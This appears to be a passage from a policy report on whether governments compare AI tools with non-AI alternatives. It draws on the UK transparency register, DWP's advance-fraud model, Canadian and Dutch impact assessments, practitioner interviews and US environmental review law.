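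Neither document estimates what the appointments would cost or save, and one of them should have. If each appointment took an official 20 minutes, seeing 1.4 million people would take about 470,000 hours, the work of nearly 300 full-time staff. At £40,000 each, those staff would cost roughly £12 million a year. The department estimates the fraud and error that remain on advances at between nothing and £60 million, so the appointments might save money or waste it. They would also delay payment to people who need money quickly. The model delays only some of those people, and the median delay for a request that it flags and an official then approves is one day. The department may well be right to prefer the model.

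DWP's evidence is that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud as a random sample, which is a weak baseline. The calculation behind the figure is also unclear. In the annex to the fairness assessment, DWP explains that it combined random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions" and compared the share of frauds in this mixture with the share among requests the model had flagged, which gave a ratio of 2.9.

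That figure would be impossible if half of the mixture came from each group. The share of requests that officials confirm as fraudulent would then be at least half as high in the mixture as in the high-risk group, even if they found no fraud among the low-risk requests, so the ratio could not exceed 2. The department presumably took the same fraction of each group, so that the mixture resembled all requests, or adjusted the result afterwards.

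On that reading, a flagged request is 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one. If one request in 20 were fraudulent, about 14.5% of flagged requests would be fraudulent, and more than 85 in every 100 people flagged would be honest. DWP publishes the ratio but neither of the two rates behind it. In the register, it withholds 17 of the record's 51 fields, including the model's name, under a legal exemption for law enforcement. Some secrecy about how the model spots fraud is reasonable, but publishing the share of correct flags seems unlikely to help a fraudster.

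The fairness assessment discloses more about how errors differ between groups. DWP compared how often the model flagged claimants in each group with how often an official then refused the advance. It counts a refusal as a correct flag. Both figures are relative to claimants aged 35 to 44 for age and to UK nationals for nationality.

| Group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
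|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness (compared with none) | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and its flags on them were more often wrong, so they were more than 2.8 times as likely to be flagged and then cleared. It flagged claimants over 65 more than 49 times as often as the comparison group, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. The department could not study any protected characteristic other than age because too few flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions. The assessment therefore contains nothing on race or sex, and only an indirect measure related to disability.

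DWP wrote that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups, and promised to retrain it. It still judged that concerns about discrimination were minimal and that continued use was "reasonable and proportionate". This judgment uses the language of the legal test but leaves out the comparison with a less intrusive method that the test includes.

Critics have focused on the bias. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that an earlier internal analysis had also found significant disparities involving age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained the analysis under freedom of information law, and the charity's Caroline Selman accused the department of a "hurt first, fix later" approach. The National Audit Office, which audits the department's accounts, had warned in 2023 that the department's ability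 to test for unfair effects was limited.

A proper comparison would help both sides of this argument. DWP has not published the same figures for the old appointments or for its other fraud controls, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model treats older people and foreigners worse than the methods it replaced or now runs alongside. Amsterdam's caseworkers had their own bias, and British officials may have been biased too.

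### How the template invites short answers

Part of the problem is the template's wording. An earlier version, in *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, had a field for "non-algorithmic alternatives considered" or a description of how officials had made the decision before. The current one has a separate field for the previous process and labels the other field "Alternatives considered", so a list of rival language models counts as an answer. The police used the older layout and wrote about their checklist, while Ofsted and the business department used later layouts and wrote about software. Seven records are too few to show that the wording caused the difference, but the students in the classroom trial of assessment forms also tended to think about whatever their form mentioned.

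The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), includes a model answer about a fictional council that buys a tool to allocate school places. The council considered keeping its current process but decided against it because one member of staff runs the complicated spreadsheets and might leave. It also looked at "a range of technical options" with schools and parents.

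An official who copies this example will dismiss the old process in a sentence and then discuss technology. The fictional council could have removed the risk it gives as its reason by training a second member of staff. Its tool also includes a commercial neural network that estimates travel time to school, which the council never compares with the distance measure it already uses. Some ministries may have written better answers than this example, but the guidance does not call for this.

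The guidance says that most teams need about three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, or roughly four to six minutes a field in the layout that DWP used. That is enough time to summarise an analysis done months earlier, but a team that first sees the question in the template only has time to write a sentence about software.

In *Opening up our code and logic for algorithmic decision making* (2022), members of a government team that took part in the standard's pilot say that the template helped them reflect on their approach, clarify their assumptions and justify a tool they already maintained. They list alternatives together with the tool's technical workings among the things they had to explain, which suggests that they too read the question as one about design.

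### What Canadian assessments reveal

Canada's published assessments contain even less about alternatives, because departments answer the main question by ticking a box. The "Yes" in the assessment of the employment insurance tool could mean that the department compared the options carefully or only discussed them briefly, so readers have to rely on the follow-up explanation of why it preferred automation.

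The order of the questions doesn't help. In a copy of the questionnaire on GCcollab, a Canadian government collaboration site, the section on reasons for automation starts with the team's motivation for introducing it. The first ready-made answers are reducing a backlog, improving the quality of decisions and lowering transaction costs. A team therefore makes its case for automation before it reaches the question on alternatives, the reverse of the Australian order.

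Many assessments, including the immigration department's early ones, don't answer the question about alternatives because they predate its introduction in 2023. One example is the assessment for the department's system that sorts visitor visa applications. Many tools also have no published assessment. When Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario and her colleagues launched a register in 2024 of about 300 automated tools that Canadian public bodies had used or tested, departments had published only around 20 assessments. Some of those tools were pilots and some fell outside the directive, so the gap doesn't measure how many departments broke the rule, but readers can see official reasons for only a small part of what the government has tried.

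### Surveillance reports in American cities

Some American cities ask for more detail, and they ask before a department buys anything. Oakland, California's 2018 Surveillance and Community Safety Ordinance requires a department that wants surveillance technology to write an impact report summarising every alternative method it considered, whether or not the method involves new technology. The report must give the costs and benefits of each alternative and explain why each is inadequate. A commission of residents reviews the proposal, and the city council then votes on it in public.

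Oakland's rule is stronger than the British and Canadian ones in two ways. A department can't answer with just a list of rival products, because the ordinance expressly covers methods without new technology. The council must also consider whether a cheaper or less intrusive alternative would be as effective, so the comparison can end a project. If the business department had followed this procedure, councillors would have asked before the trial began, rather than after it ended, why staff needed Redbox.

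The wording still favours the proposal, because asking a department to explain why each alternative is "inadequate" shows it which conclusion the city expects. The department also only has to list the alternatives it considered, so a team that considers fewer has less to report. The council's own test is the strict version of necessity, and face matching in the examination hall passed it.

Whether these reports have changed what cities buy is largely unknown. The most relevant academic study, *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* by Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft (2019), examined Seattle's ordinance in detail and surveyed rules in five other cities. It looked at what the laws cover and how officials describe technology, but did not count purchases before and after the laws. It found that in some notable cases city employees did not realise that the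 surveillance technologies they were describing relied on algorithms or machine learning, so they could not have compared them with non-AI versions.

Such a count would be hard to interpret in any case. Cities that pass these ordinances tend to distrust surveillance already, so they might have bought less even without the ordinances. A department may also shrink a proposal to get it through the commission and still go ahead with the purchase. The most informative comparison would track similar requests, such as those for licence plate readers, in cities with and without a required report and record what each city bought.

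### Tools that leave no trace

The biggest gap in the British register is that, under the official guidance, bodies publish a record when they pilot or deploy a tool but don't have to publish one for a tool they drop earlier. If a team compares its idea with a simpler method, finds the simpler method better and stops, the public doesn't see that comparison.

In the invented example, the duty to compare stops six harmful systems in every 100 projects. The register would then hold 94 records, each for a tool the body preferred to its alternatives. If the duty stopped nothing, the register would hold 100 such records. A reader who doesn't know how many projects started can't tell the two situations apart. The lack of a real comparison in seven records therefore doesn't prove that officials never make one, since the best comparisons may have ended their projects, but it is some evidence that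 the tools that went ahead were poorly analysed.

One dropped tool was documented because it had reached a pilot. The Food Standards Agency commissioned a model to help councils decide which restaurants and shops to inspect first. The agency's register entry, *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*, describes a web application that predicts which businesses may break hygiene rules. According to *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* (2024), a post on a personal blog, 15 councils tried it for six weeks in 2022, at a cost of £100,000. Many councils found their own ways to clear the backlog of inspections left by the pandemic, and the agency said that automation raised too many ethical questions.

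The Food Standards Agency's own case study, *Developing an AI based proof of concept that prioritises businesses*, gives a vaguer explanation for the project's end than the blog does: "multiple reasons and competing priorities". The blog reports that councils solved the problem without the tool, which is what an alternative analysis should uncover. Another agency with an inspection backlog would want to know how they did it, but could not learn this from the official explanation.

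In January 2025 *The Guardian* reported, based on freedom of information requests, that DWP had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including one meant to help jobcentre staff and another meant to speed up disability payments. Officials mentioned false starts and questions about whether systems were reliable and could work at scale. A team can drop a project for these reasons without considering any alternative, so a longer list of dropped projects would not by itself show that the duty works. The list would need to give the reason for each decision.

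The government may already hold some of this evidence. The guidance encourages teams to start the record during design, partly to keep an internal account of the tools they considered, and says that the government will keep records of tools not yet in use without publishing them. Outsiders can ask for the central team's records. When someone requested every police submission, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* confirmed that there were only two, both already public. A similar request for unpublished records might show how many projects stopped and what officials wrote under "Alternatives considered", if the teams sent in their drafts.

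Academic work on the registers has mostly addressed other questions. The Global Partnership on AI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) presents case studies of the repositories in Chile, the EU and the UK. No published study appears to have classified the answers on alternatives across a whole register, although a small team could read every British record in a few weeks.

*Dutch Comfort* (2021), by Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, makes a more basic criticism. Replying to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised the registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki, it argues that such registers make AI in public services look normal and encourage "ethics theater". The missing records support part of this argument, since a list containing only tools that officials adopted makes adoption look like the usual result of careful thought. But Smart Check's history shows that a register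 entry can also help critics, who learn from it that a system exists and which assessments to ask for.

Publishing rejected projects would answer some of this criticism and take little effort. The register's search page already labels tools as "Pre-deployment" or "Retired", so the government could add a label for tools that officials decided against. Departments might resist, because a list of abandoned ideas tends to attract headlines about waste. They could limit the embarrassment by publishing two sentences for each project, one on the problem and one on what they did instead.

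## What practitioners say about doing the assessments

The short answers in the British register don't show how much thought came before them. Researchers have interviewed the people who carry out assessments, mostly about privacy assessments, which are older and more common than AI ones. Few of the interviews deal directly with non-AI alternatives, so the closest evidence is what people say about necessity, timing and their power to stop a project.

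### Twenty-six privacy professionals

For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 people from 17 countries who carry out, review or advise on these assessments, including DPIAs under the GDPR. The interviews took place between February and April 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Most of the interviewees were consultants, lawyers or data protection officers, and 19 worked in Europe. One had done two assessments and another about a thousand.

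Five participants said that organisations mostly treat the assessment as an afterthought, and a Dutch consultant added that changes are harder to make by then. Half of the participants use a short preliminary check to decide whether a project needs a full assessment, so some projects never get one. An American consultant warned that a team can answer no to a broad question, such as whether the project uses personal data, and move on. The consultant preferred specific questions about names or biometric data, which are harder to evade. Canada's yes-or-no item on non-automated processes has the same weakness as the broad questions.

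The work often falls to one person. A Lithuanian consultant said this happens in 99% of cases, surely not meaning it literally, but six of the 26 reported little or no involvement from colleagues or senior managers. Of the 21 who talked about consulting the people whose data a system would use, 11 said that it rarely or never happened and five said that they did it. A privacy officer working alone can describe what data a repair tool would need, but is less likely to know whether one more clerk could do the job or to hear from tenants who might suggest a better form.

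Twelve participants had no explicit criterion for judging whether an assessment was good enough. Nine checked whether it identified risks and measures against them, and nine checked whether it was complete. Some gave more than one answer. GSMA's box-ticking form for the Barcelona trade fair might well have passed a completeness check.

The answers on trade-offs are the most relevant here, because a DPIA considers alternatives as part of its necessity test. Wairimu and colleagues asked how participants handle conflicts between goals, such as collecting less data and training a more accurate AI model. Of the 25 who answered, nine said they assess such trade-offs, and seven leave the decision to the company. One had never assessed a trade-off and thought trying would only add to the burden. Several called necessity and proportionality important, but most had no method for weighing them. So in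 many organisations, Europe's strictest rule on alternatives depends on one person's judgment, without an agreed method.

A Dutch data protection officer said that an organisation must limit its data to what is necessary and proportionate for its goal, but need not use the smallest possible amount. That is a fair reading of the law, but it leaves the organisation free to choose the goal, as the examination board was.

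Two participants described stricter approaches. A British privacy adviser weighs data minimisation against the needs of AI training, but would stop a project if they found that all of it was high risk. The head of privacy and AI governance at a Polish organisation dislikes trade-offs and blocks an activity if the risks are too high. Both were describing their general practice, and Wairimu and colleagues don't mention a particular project that either of them stopped or say what the organisation did instead.

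Blocking a project for being too risky is also different from comparing it with an alternative. Such a veto stops the worst systems but lets through any system with tolerable risks, even if a cheaper method would work as well. The council's repair tool would probably pass without anyone having to consider the extra question on the form.

A high risk rating doesn't always stop a project either. A privacy manager in Brazil said that when the organisation can't reduce a high risk in time, it goes to senior leaders, who formally accept it. At another Brazilian organisation, projects could go ahead while staff were still putting the safeguards in place.

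The interview guide included a question on whether an assessment had led to changes in the system, but none on whether the organisation had considered doing without the system. Wairimu and colleagues don't report how many participants could point to a change. Of the 24 participants who named a benefit for their organisation, 11 mentioned compliance and governance, eight said the assessment lets managers see what is going on, and six mentioned greater awareness. The paper doesn't list dropping a system or finding a simpler one as a benefit. Participants might have described such cases if the interviewers had asked about them.

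The figures don't show how common these answers are among practitioners generally, because the researchers started with people they knew and asked them to suggest others. They don't claim that the 26 participants are typical. The participants also had their own interests. A consultant who says that clients start too late and spend too little is partly arguing for more consulting work. Admitting to having no criterion for a good assessment doesn't make a practitioner look good, so that answer deserves more trust than the complaints about clients.

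### What earlier reviews found

For *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (2024), Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues searched four databases in November 2023 and found 45 studies of privacy assessments in real use. Thirty contained original research, and only four of those used surveys. Seventeen were at least partly first-hand accounts by people who had worked on the assessments, at organisations including Nokia, Siemens and Vodafone. So much of the praise in this literature comes from people describing their own programmes.

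Even so, practitioners in the studies had many criticisms. They described assessments that teams completed as routine and then "put on a shelf". Other assessments arrived after the organisation had fixed the design and spent most of the money. A practitioner in New Zealand pointed out that both staff and hired consultants earn their living by delivering work that pleases whoever pays them. Another account described tension over the final wording of reports, which was meant to mask the main problems so that critics had less to use.

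Two of the three people behind the 2026 interviews also worked on this review, so the agreement between the two studies is a little less convincing. But the review collects what other researchers heard, much of it before the GDPR made any assessment compulsory. Complaints that assessments are done late and without care seem to have continued after the law changed.

*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies from 1995 to March 2022 and found little or no work that measured the law against its own objectives. Researchers had concentrated on what was easy to collect, such as privacy policies and data access requests, and had rarely examined DPIAs. By then, nobody had compared similar projects with and without a DPIA to see which did less harm. The 2026 interviews can't supply that comparison either, because everyone interviewed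 was working with assessments.

### One law, two agencies

Interviews show how assessments go wrong in general, but a comparison of two US agencies shows more about why one goes better than another. Under the E-Government Act of 2002, US federal agencies must complete a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy technology that handles identifiable personal information. OMB's guidance on the Act told them to discuss alternatives and explain their final choice of design, which made this an early duty to justify design choices. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares how two departments carried out this duty for the same technology, a radio chip that a machine can read from a distance.

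| | State Department | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chip would go | US passports | Entry and exit forms of foreign visitors at land borders |
| Assessment | One and a half pages | 48 pages |
| Treatment of options | No discussion of alternative technologies, risks or safeguards | Threats, safeguards and reasons for the design |
| Result | Adopted with significant changes, amid outside criticism | Tested, then abandoned in 2007 |
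| Covered systems with a complete assessment, by the agency's own count | 151% | 24% |

The last row shows why counting documents can mislead. The State Department reported more assessments than it had systems to assess, because agencies used different terms in their returns, and its passport assessment was nearly empty. DHS wrote the thorough assessment but had no proper one for about three-quarters of its covered systems. Compliance figures would have wrongly ranked State above DHS on this technology. They would also have correctly shown that DHS was neglecting most of its other systems, so its good work on one programme is little evidence of how the department performs as a whole.

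Since the law and the technology were the same, Bamberger and Mulligan point to differences between the agencies in structure, culture, staff and professional expertise, in the independence of the people responsible for privacy, and in outside scrutiny. When Congress created DHS, it required the department to appoint a privacy officer, and DHS also had a data privacy advisory committee that kept asking about the programme. They argue that privacy is a secondary task for any agency, and that a procedure alone does little to change routines built around its main task.

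Two cases aren't enough to separate these causes. The programmes also differed in ways unrelated to privacy staff. One of the two former officials Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed had been the first to hold the DHS privacy post, so she had reason to think well of it.

The DHS programme is the clearest case in this literature of an assessment that contributed to a decision to have no tool. The department tested chips in paper forms at five border crossings, where they proved unreliable. Government auditors then found that the system could not show that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered, because the chip tracked only the form. In February 2007 the Secretary of Homeland Security announced that the department was abandoning the system. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessment, along with continuing attention from the advisory committee, Congress and the public,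 greatly helped to bring about that decision.

Their judgment is plausible, but a system that failed at its main purpose might have ended anyway. The department dropped the chip because of evidence from a trial, as with Amsterdam's Smart Check, and not because something simpler worked better. The assessment may have helped by making the department state what the system was for, which gave the auditors something to test it against.

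Later accounts suggest that American practice stayed uneven. EPIC's *Comments to OMB* (2024) lists agencies that had failed to complete required assessments over the previous decade, including the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and DHS itself. EPIC is a campaign group that looks for such failures and sues over them, so its list doesn't show how common they are. GAO, Congress's audit office, has made 62 recommendations to agencies on their privacy programmes and asked OMB to help them carry out the assessments better.

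### The Dutch assessment in use

AI assessments are newer, and fewer people have done them. Only five of the 26 professionals said they had carried out a FRIA, and 16 had not or didn't know the term. Several complained that there was no accepted method, and one feared "assessment fatigue" from filling in one form after another. A Belgian researcher said the organisation that writes the FRIA may have little power to fix risks in a product built by a much larger company. Its strongest response is then to decline to buy the product, and it loses that option when it signs the contract.

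Two of the five had used the Dutch FRAIA, the AI assessment that researchers have observed most closely in use. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilots, run mostly in 2023, at bodies that included the tax administration, the education inspectorate and several municipalities. A moderator led each team of three to twenty people through the questions in about five hours, usually spread over two or three days. For a team of ten, that comes to 50 hours of staff time, at least ten times what the British government expects for a transparency record.

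The assessments took time, but they let legal, technical and ethical staff hear each other's reasons, and people who had doubted the exercise came away with a higher opinion of it. Outside developers who attended helped the officials understand what they had bought. In some pilots, the discussion raised ethical problems serious enough for the team to go back to the people responsible for the algorithm, even though no fundamental right was at stake.

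Having too many people in the assessment group with nothing to contribute slowed the discussion and annoyed the other participants. But when an organisation invited only people who could answer the questions, nobody was there to ask critical ones. This is a particular risk for an analysis of alternatives, because the people who know most about a proposed system are usually the ones proposing it.

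Participants often didn't know when they had answered a question well enough, much like the 12 professionals with no criterion. Some organisations had not decided why they were doing the assessment, who would receive it or whether it would feed into a decision to go ahead. Straatman and colleagues warn that teams may treat the FRAIA as a "checkbox" when it becomes a condition for using an algorithm. They say that if the team concludes an algorithm is unnecessary or does disproportionate harm, that is a reason to change or stop it, but a favourable conclusion is not by itself a reason to go ahead.

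The summary of the pilots reports new insights and better conversations, but doesn't mention any project that was ended or replaced with something simpler. Feedback came from a half-hour evaluation session with each organisation, so the pilots were not set up to find out what happened to the algorithms afterwards.

The participants were also unusual. The ministry behind the pilots first invited only municipalities. When too few applied, it opened the scheme to other bodies, but it still had trouble filling the places. Some organisations had no suitable case or could not spare the staff. Others had a case but too little internal support for examining it. Those that took part usually did so because a privacy adviser, data ethics consultant or chief information officer had come forward. The study was therefore less likely to include the organisations where an assessment would most likely become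 a paperwork exercise.

The people running the pilots had a stake in them too. One stated aim was to encourage use of the FRAIA, which Utrecht University had developed and offers training on. A journal article on the same pilots, *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), states that the ministry paid for them and commissioned the university's Data School, where the article's authors work, to help run them. In an interview on a Dutch government site, *FRAIA in Action* (2024), two of the report's authors say that participants are "always positively surprised". That may be true of 15 willing organisations with a free moderator, but it isn't evidence of how a reluctant organisation would find filling in the form alone. Some of the pilot organisations doubted that they could manage without help.

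The pilots used an older version of the form. According to *AI in the public sector*, by the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, a revision in February 2026 brought the form into line with the AI Act.

### How agencies decide to adopt AI

Studies of adoption look at an earlier stage, how organizations come to consider an AI system. Kawakami and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, interviewed 16 people in public agencies who make adoption decisions. Legal constraints and contractors shaped their choices. Even when they wanted to involve frontline workers and the people affected, who are the most likely to know a simpler way to do the job, they faced practical barriers.

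In a related project, Kawakami and colleagues worked with four American agencies and three community groups on a guidebook of questions for agencies to consider before committing to a system. The questions start with the proposed system's goals, then cover law, data and governance. The participants wanted a structured way to decide whether to proceed at all, which suggests that their agencies didn't have one.

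*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), based on interviews with 18 employees of seven American cities, found that AI often arrives without going through the conventional purchasing process. Purchasing should be a natural point to require an alternative analysis, since someone has to approve the spending, but a city that requires it only in formal tenders will miss tools acquired in other ways. Canada avoids some of this problem by requiring its questionnaire for systems used in decisions, however the department obtained them.

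Once an organisation has adopted an AI tool, individual staff decide whether to use it. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed experts in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, and identified four things that influence this choice: the person's background, their view of the AI, the consequences for themselves, and the likely effects on others. The quality of the existing method isn't listed as a separate factor, though it may well affect people's view of the AI. If caseworkers are free to ignore a tool and mostly do, they are making an unrecorded comparison with the existing method, which the organisation could learn from.

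*Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*, by Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, is based on interviews with ten people from British police organisations and six from companies and consultancies. The interviews took place in early 2022, when the UK's algorithmic transparency standard was new and voluntary. Interviewees worried that it would become an administrative burden with no benefit to the police or the public. They disagreed about when to fill it in. One police interviewee liked the idea of submitting a light version while a force was still considering a tool, because early feedback could "save a lot of hard work". Others didn't want to publish anything about experiments.

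Zilka and colleagues also cite a parliamentary inquiry which found that police forces often abandon new technology soon after testing it, usually without giving a formal reason, so an outsider can't tell whether anybody compared the tool with something else. The researchers caution that people who volunteer to talk about transparency may like it more than their colleagues do. Some interviewees had never completed the standard, so their fears about the burden were partly guesses.

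### When the work has an effect

People who describe assessments that influenced a project often mention similar conditions. The assessment started early, outsiders examined it, the public could read the result, or somebody had the authority to stop the project. No study here has tested these conditions by comparing otherwise similar projects with and without them. An organisation that gives its privacy officer a veto probably already cared about privacy, and that concern may have influenced its projects more than the veto did.

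Doing the assessment early has the widest support, with the 2026 interviews, the older studies and the Dutch pilots all favouring it. However, a developer in the pilots complained that many of the questions come too soon to answer properly. Some privacy professionals deal with this by returning to the assessment as the project develops, much as Mantelero proposed for the FRIA. But six of the 26 professionals said that organisations don't review assessments once they are complete.

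Giving assessors authority is harder than getting the timing right. The British and Polish professionals could say no, but a Belgian consultant said it was "up to the company" to decide what to do about a conflict. Requiring signatures seems to help where assessors have no veto. A Dutch study in the review by Iwaya and colleagues found that assessments were better when the main people responsible had to sign them.

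The interviews don't cover a further difficulty with alternatives. A data protection officer who can refuse an AI system usually has no budget to hire a clerk or redesign a form, so refusal leaves the old process in place, with whatever faults led someone to propose the AI. The person who signs the analysis should ideally be able to pay for any of the options in it, and that is more likely to be the head of the service than the data protection officer.

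Outside review made a visible difference in both American cases. Critics forced changes to the passport chip after an assessment had raised no issues, and DHS was under review by its committee and Congress throughout. Regulators provide such review less often than the law might suggest. Seven of the 26 professionals saw enforcement by data protection authorities as weak, and several said that authorities don't follow up on DPIAs. The Dutch pilots relied instead on a moderator with no stake in the algorithm, which is cheaper, but a moderator can only press participants and has no power over their decisions.

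The evidence on publishing the assessments is the most mixed. Ten of the 21 professionals who discussed it said organisations don't publish them, and five said theirs do. Publication lets outsiders find gaps, as it did for the critics of a one-and-a-half-page assessment. But some people in the older studies said they would be more guarded if the public could read everything, and the account of softened wording suggests they would be right to expect pressure. Teams that expect hostile readers may leave an alternative they nearly chose out of the assessment.

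American law required agencies to publish the finished assessment where practicable, but in 2006 a federal court refused EPIC's request for drafts about an airline passenger screening system because the drafts were part of the deliberations before a decision. This protects frank discussion while the choice is open. However, the public sees only the options the agency kept, and by then comments can change details of the system but seldom the decision to have one.

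## What older duties to examine alternatives achieved

Interviews and registers show how officials carry out an alternative analysis. To find out what requiring one changes, researchers would have to compare organisations that have the duty with similar ones that don't, and no published study appears to have done that for AI. Outside AI, governments have imposed similar duties, some for half a century, on agencies that approve building projects or manage land, firms that use toxic chemicals, laboratories that experiment on animals, and officials who write regulations. Researchers have studied all of these duties, some much better than others.

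### Environmental review in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) is the most widely copied of these duties. By 2011, about 191 countries had similar rules or had signed up to an international version (Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa, 2019, *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*).

Before a US federal agency builds, funds or approves a project with significant environmental effects, it must write an environmental impact statement. It publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers them in a final version, and records its decision. According to the Federal Register's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), the Act as amended in 2023 requires the statement to cover "a reasonable range of alternatives". If one of these is to take no action, the agency must also analyse any environmental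 harm from not going ahead. Kanatas and Smith note that judges have called the discussion of alternatives the "heart" and the "linchpin" of the statement.

The agency doesn't have to choose the best alternative, however. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents of a ski resort planned for a national forest argued that the Forest Service had not worked out in detail how it would limit the damage. The US Supreme Court held that the Forest Service did not have to, and that an agency that has properly identified the environmental harms may decide that "other values outweigh" them. NEPA therefore imposes a duty to justify, like the Canadian and Australian rules on AI, except that people can sue to enforce it.

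Agencies have occasionally lost lawsuits because they did not study an alternative. The Forest Service had made an exception to its limits on road building in Colorado's forests so that companies could mine coal in the North Fork valley. Environmental groups proposed leaving one area, Pilot Knob, out of the exception, and the service did not study the idea in detail. The Tenth Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court, ordered the lower court to cancel the whole exception because of this omission. The appeals court rejected a similar complaint about the groups' proposal to burn off methane, so an agency does not have to study everything that its opponents suggest.

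Such rulings are probably less likely now. In 2021 the Surface Transportation Board approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the statement did not adequately cover the extra drilling and refining the line would cause. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records that the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision 8–0 in May 2025. In the opinion, reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, the majority called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and held that judges should defer to agencies on the scope and contents of a statement. Alternatives were not at issue, but the list of alternatives is part of a statement's contents. According to the law firm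 Hogan Lovells, even when a statement is inadequate, judges should leave the approval in place unless they have reason to think that more analysis could not fix the problem.

The government has also withdrawn many of the detailed rules. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Department of the Interior dropped more than 80% of its NEPA regulations in February 2026 and moved its policies to a handbook. The duty to study alternatives remains because it is in the Act itself.

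Most federal decisions never reach this stage. Clean Air Task Force (2026) found that the vast majority of energy-related federal actions get the lightest of three levels of review, which is for types of action that normally have no significant effect. Ruple and Race, in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, examined 1,499 federal court opinions from 13 years and found that only one in 450 NEPA decisions went to court.

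### Whether the review changes projects

Several researchers have compared what agencies first proposed with what they finally decided. *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (Ruple and Capone, 2016) examined oil and gas projects in four western states and found that the approved projects did substantially less environmental damage than the original proposals would have done. The reduction was larger when the environmental impact statement considered more alternatives. This is the most direct evidence that the number of alternatives matters, but there are other explanations. The biggest and most controversial projects probably attract the most alternatives and also have the most room for cuts. A company that expects to be bargained down may also ask for more than it needs.

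Ruple and Capone (2016) then studied land use plans, which set out for a decade or more where people may drill, graze cattle and drive. In *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, they compared 16 new Bureau of Land Management plans with the conditions they replaced. On average, the area open to cross-country driving fell by two thirds, from about 616,000 acres to 206,000, and the area closed to oil and gas development grew by more than 40%. The predicted numbers of wells and jobs rose slightly, but the increases were not statistically significant.

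These results are weaker than they look. Ruple and Capone tested 14 measures without adjusting for the chance that some would appear significant by luck, though they acknowledged this and called the results preliminary. With the usual strict correction, only the fall in cross-country driving remains significant. About 99.5% of that fall took place between the old conditions and the first published draft. Officials may have restricted driving because they anticipated the review, or they may have planned to do so anyway. Another law requires the bureau to revise its plans with public involvement, so the old plan is a poor guide to what the bureau would have done without NEPA.

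Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, examined 108 impact statements from 22 years and found that public comments changed the decision in 62% of cases. Agencies modified their alternatives and credited the comments in 69 of the 108. They seldom switched to an entirely new preferred option. One figure in the paper is 11% of cases, with public comments named as the reason every time, and another is 21 of 104, or about 20%. These findings depend on agencies' own explanations, and an agency has a reason to credit the public for a change it wanted anyway.

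Ulibarri and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion with a different method. For 27 water and energy projects in California, they trained software to sort the sentences of each statement into seven subjects, such as water, habitat and climate change. They reasoned that if comments had mattered, the final version should have given more space to the subjects the public raised, but they found no substantive change between drafts and final versions. An agency could move a pipeline ten miles without changing how much of the document is about water, though, so this finding and Stava's could both be true.

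Ulibarri and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Hansen and others, in which the statement itself had little influence on decisions, but the working group that formed to write it did influence them. *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025), a post on the law blog Legal Planet, describes a similar effect. An agency that must study how its projects affect fish has to hire fisheries scientists, who then speak up for fish inside the agency. One scholar found this at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. Similarly, the two agencies that assessed radio chips for travel documents differed partly because one had a privacy officer.

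There is also plenty of box-ticking. The *NEPA Effectiveness Study* by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the Act, found that some agencies treat the environmental impact statement as an end in itself. According to NRDC's *Why Is the National Environmental Policy Act So Important?*, the project manager for a bypass near the Hoover Dam admitted that his agency had "too quickly dismissed" some alternatives. His team went back to study one that environmental groups had proposed, and it added features to the project in response to comments. NRDC is a campaign group that chose this example to defend the Act.

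### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

In the late 1980s and 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to plan how they would cut their use or release of toxic chemicals. Massachusetts passed one of the best-known laws in 1989. Each covered plant must work out where it uses each listed chemical, what that use costs, and which changes could reduce it, such as a different ingredient, a redesigned process or better maintenance. A certified planner signs the plan, but the plant doesn't have to carry out any of it. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, liken this kind of rule for firms to NEPA's planning requirements for agencies.

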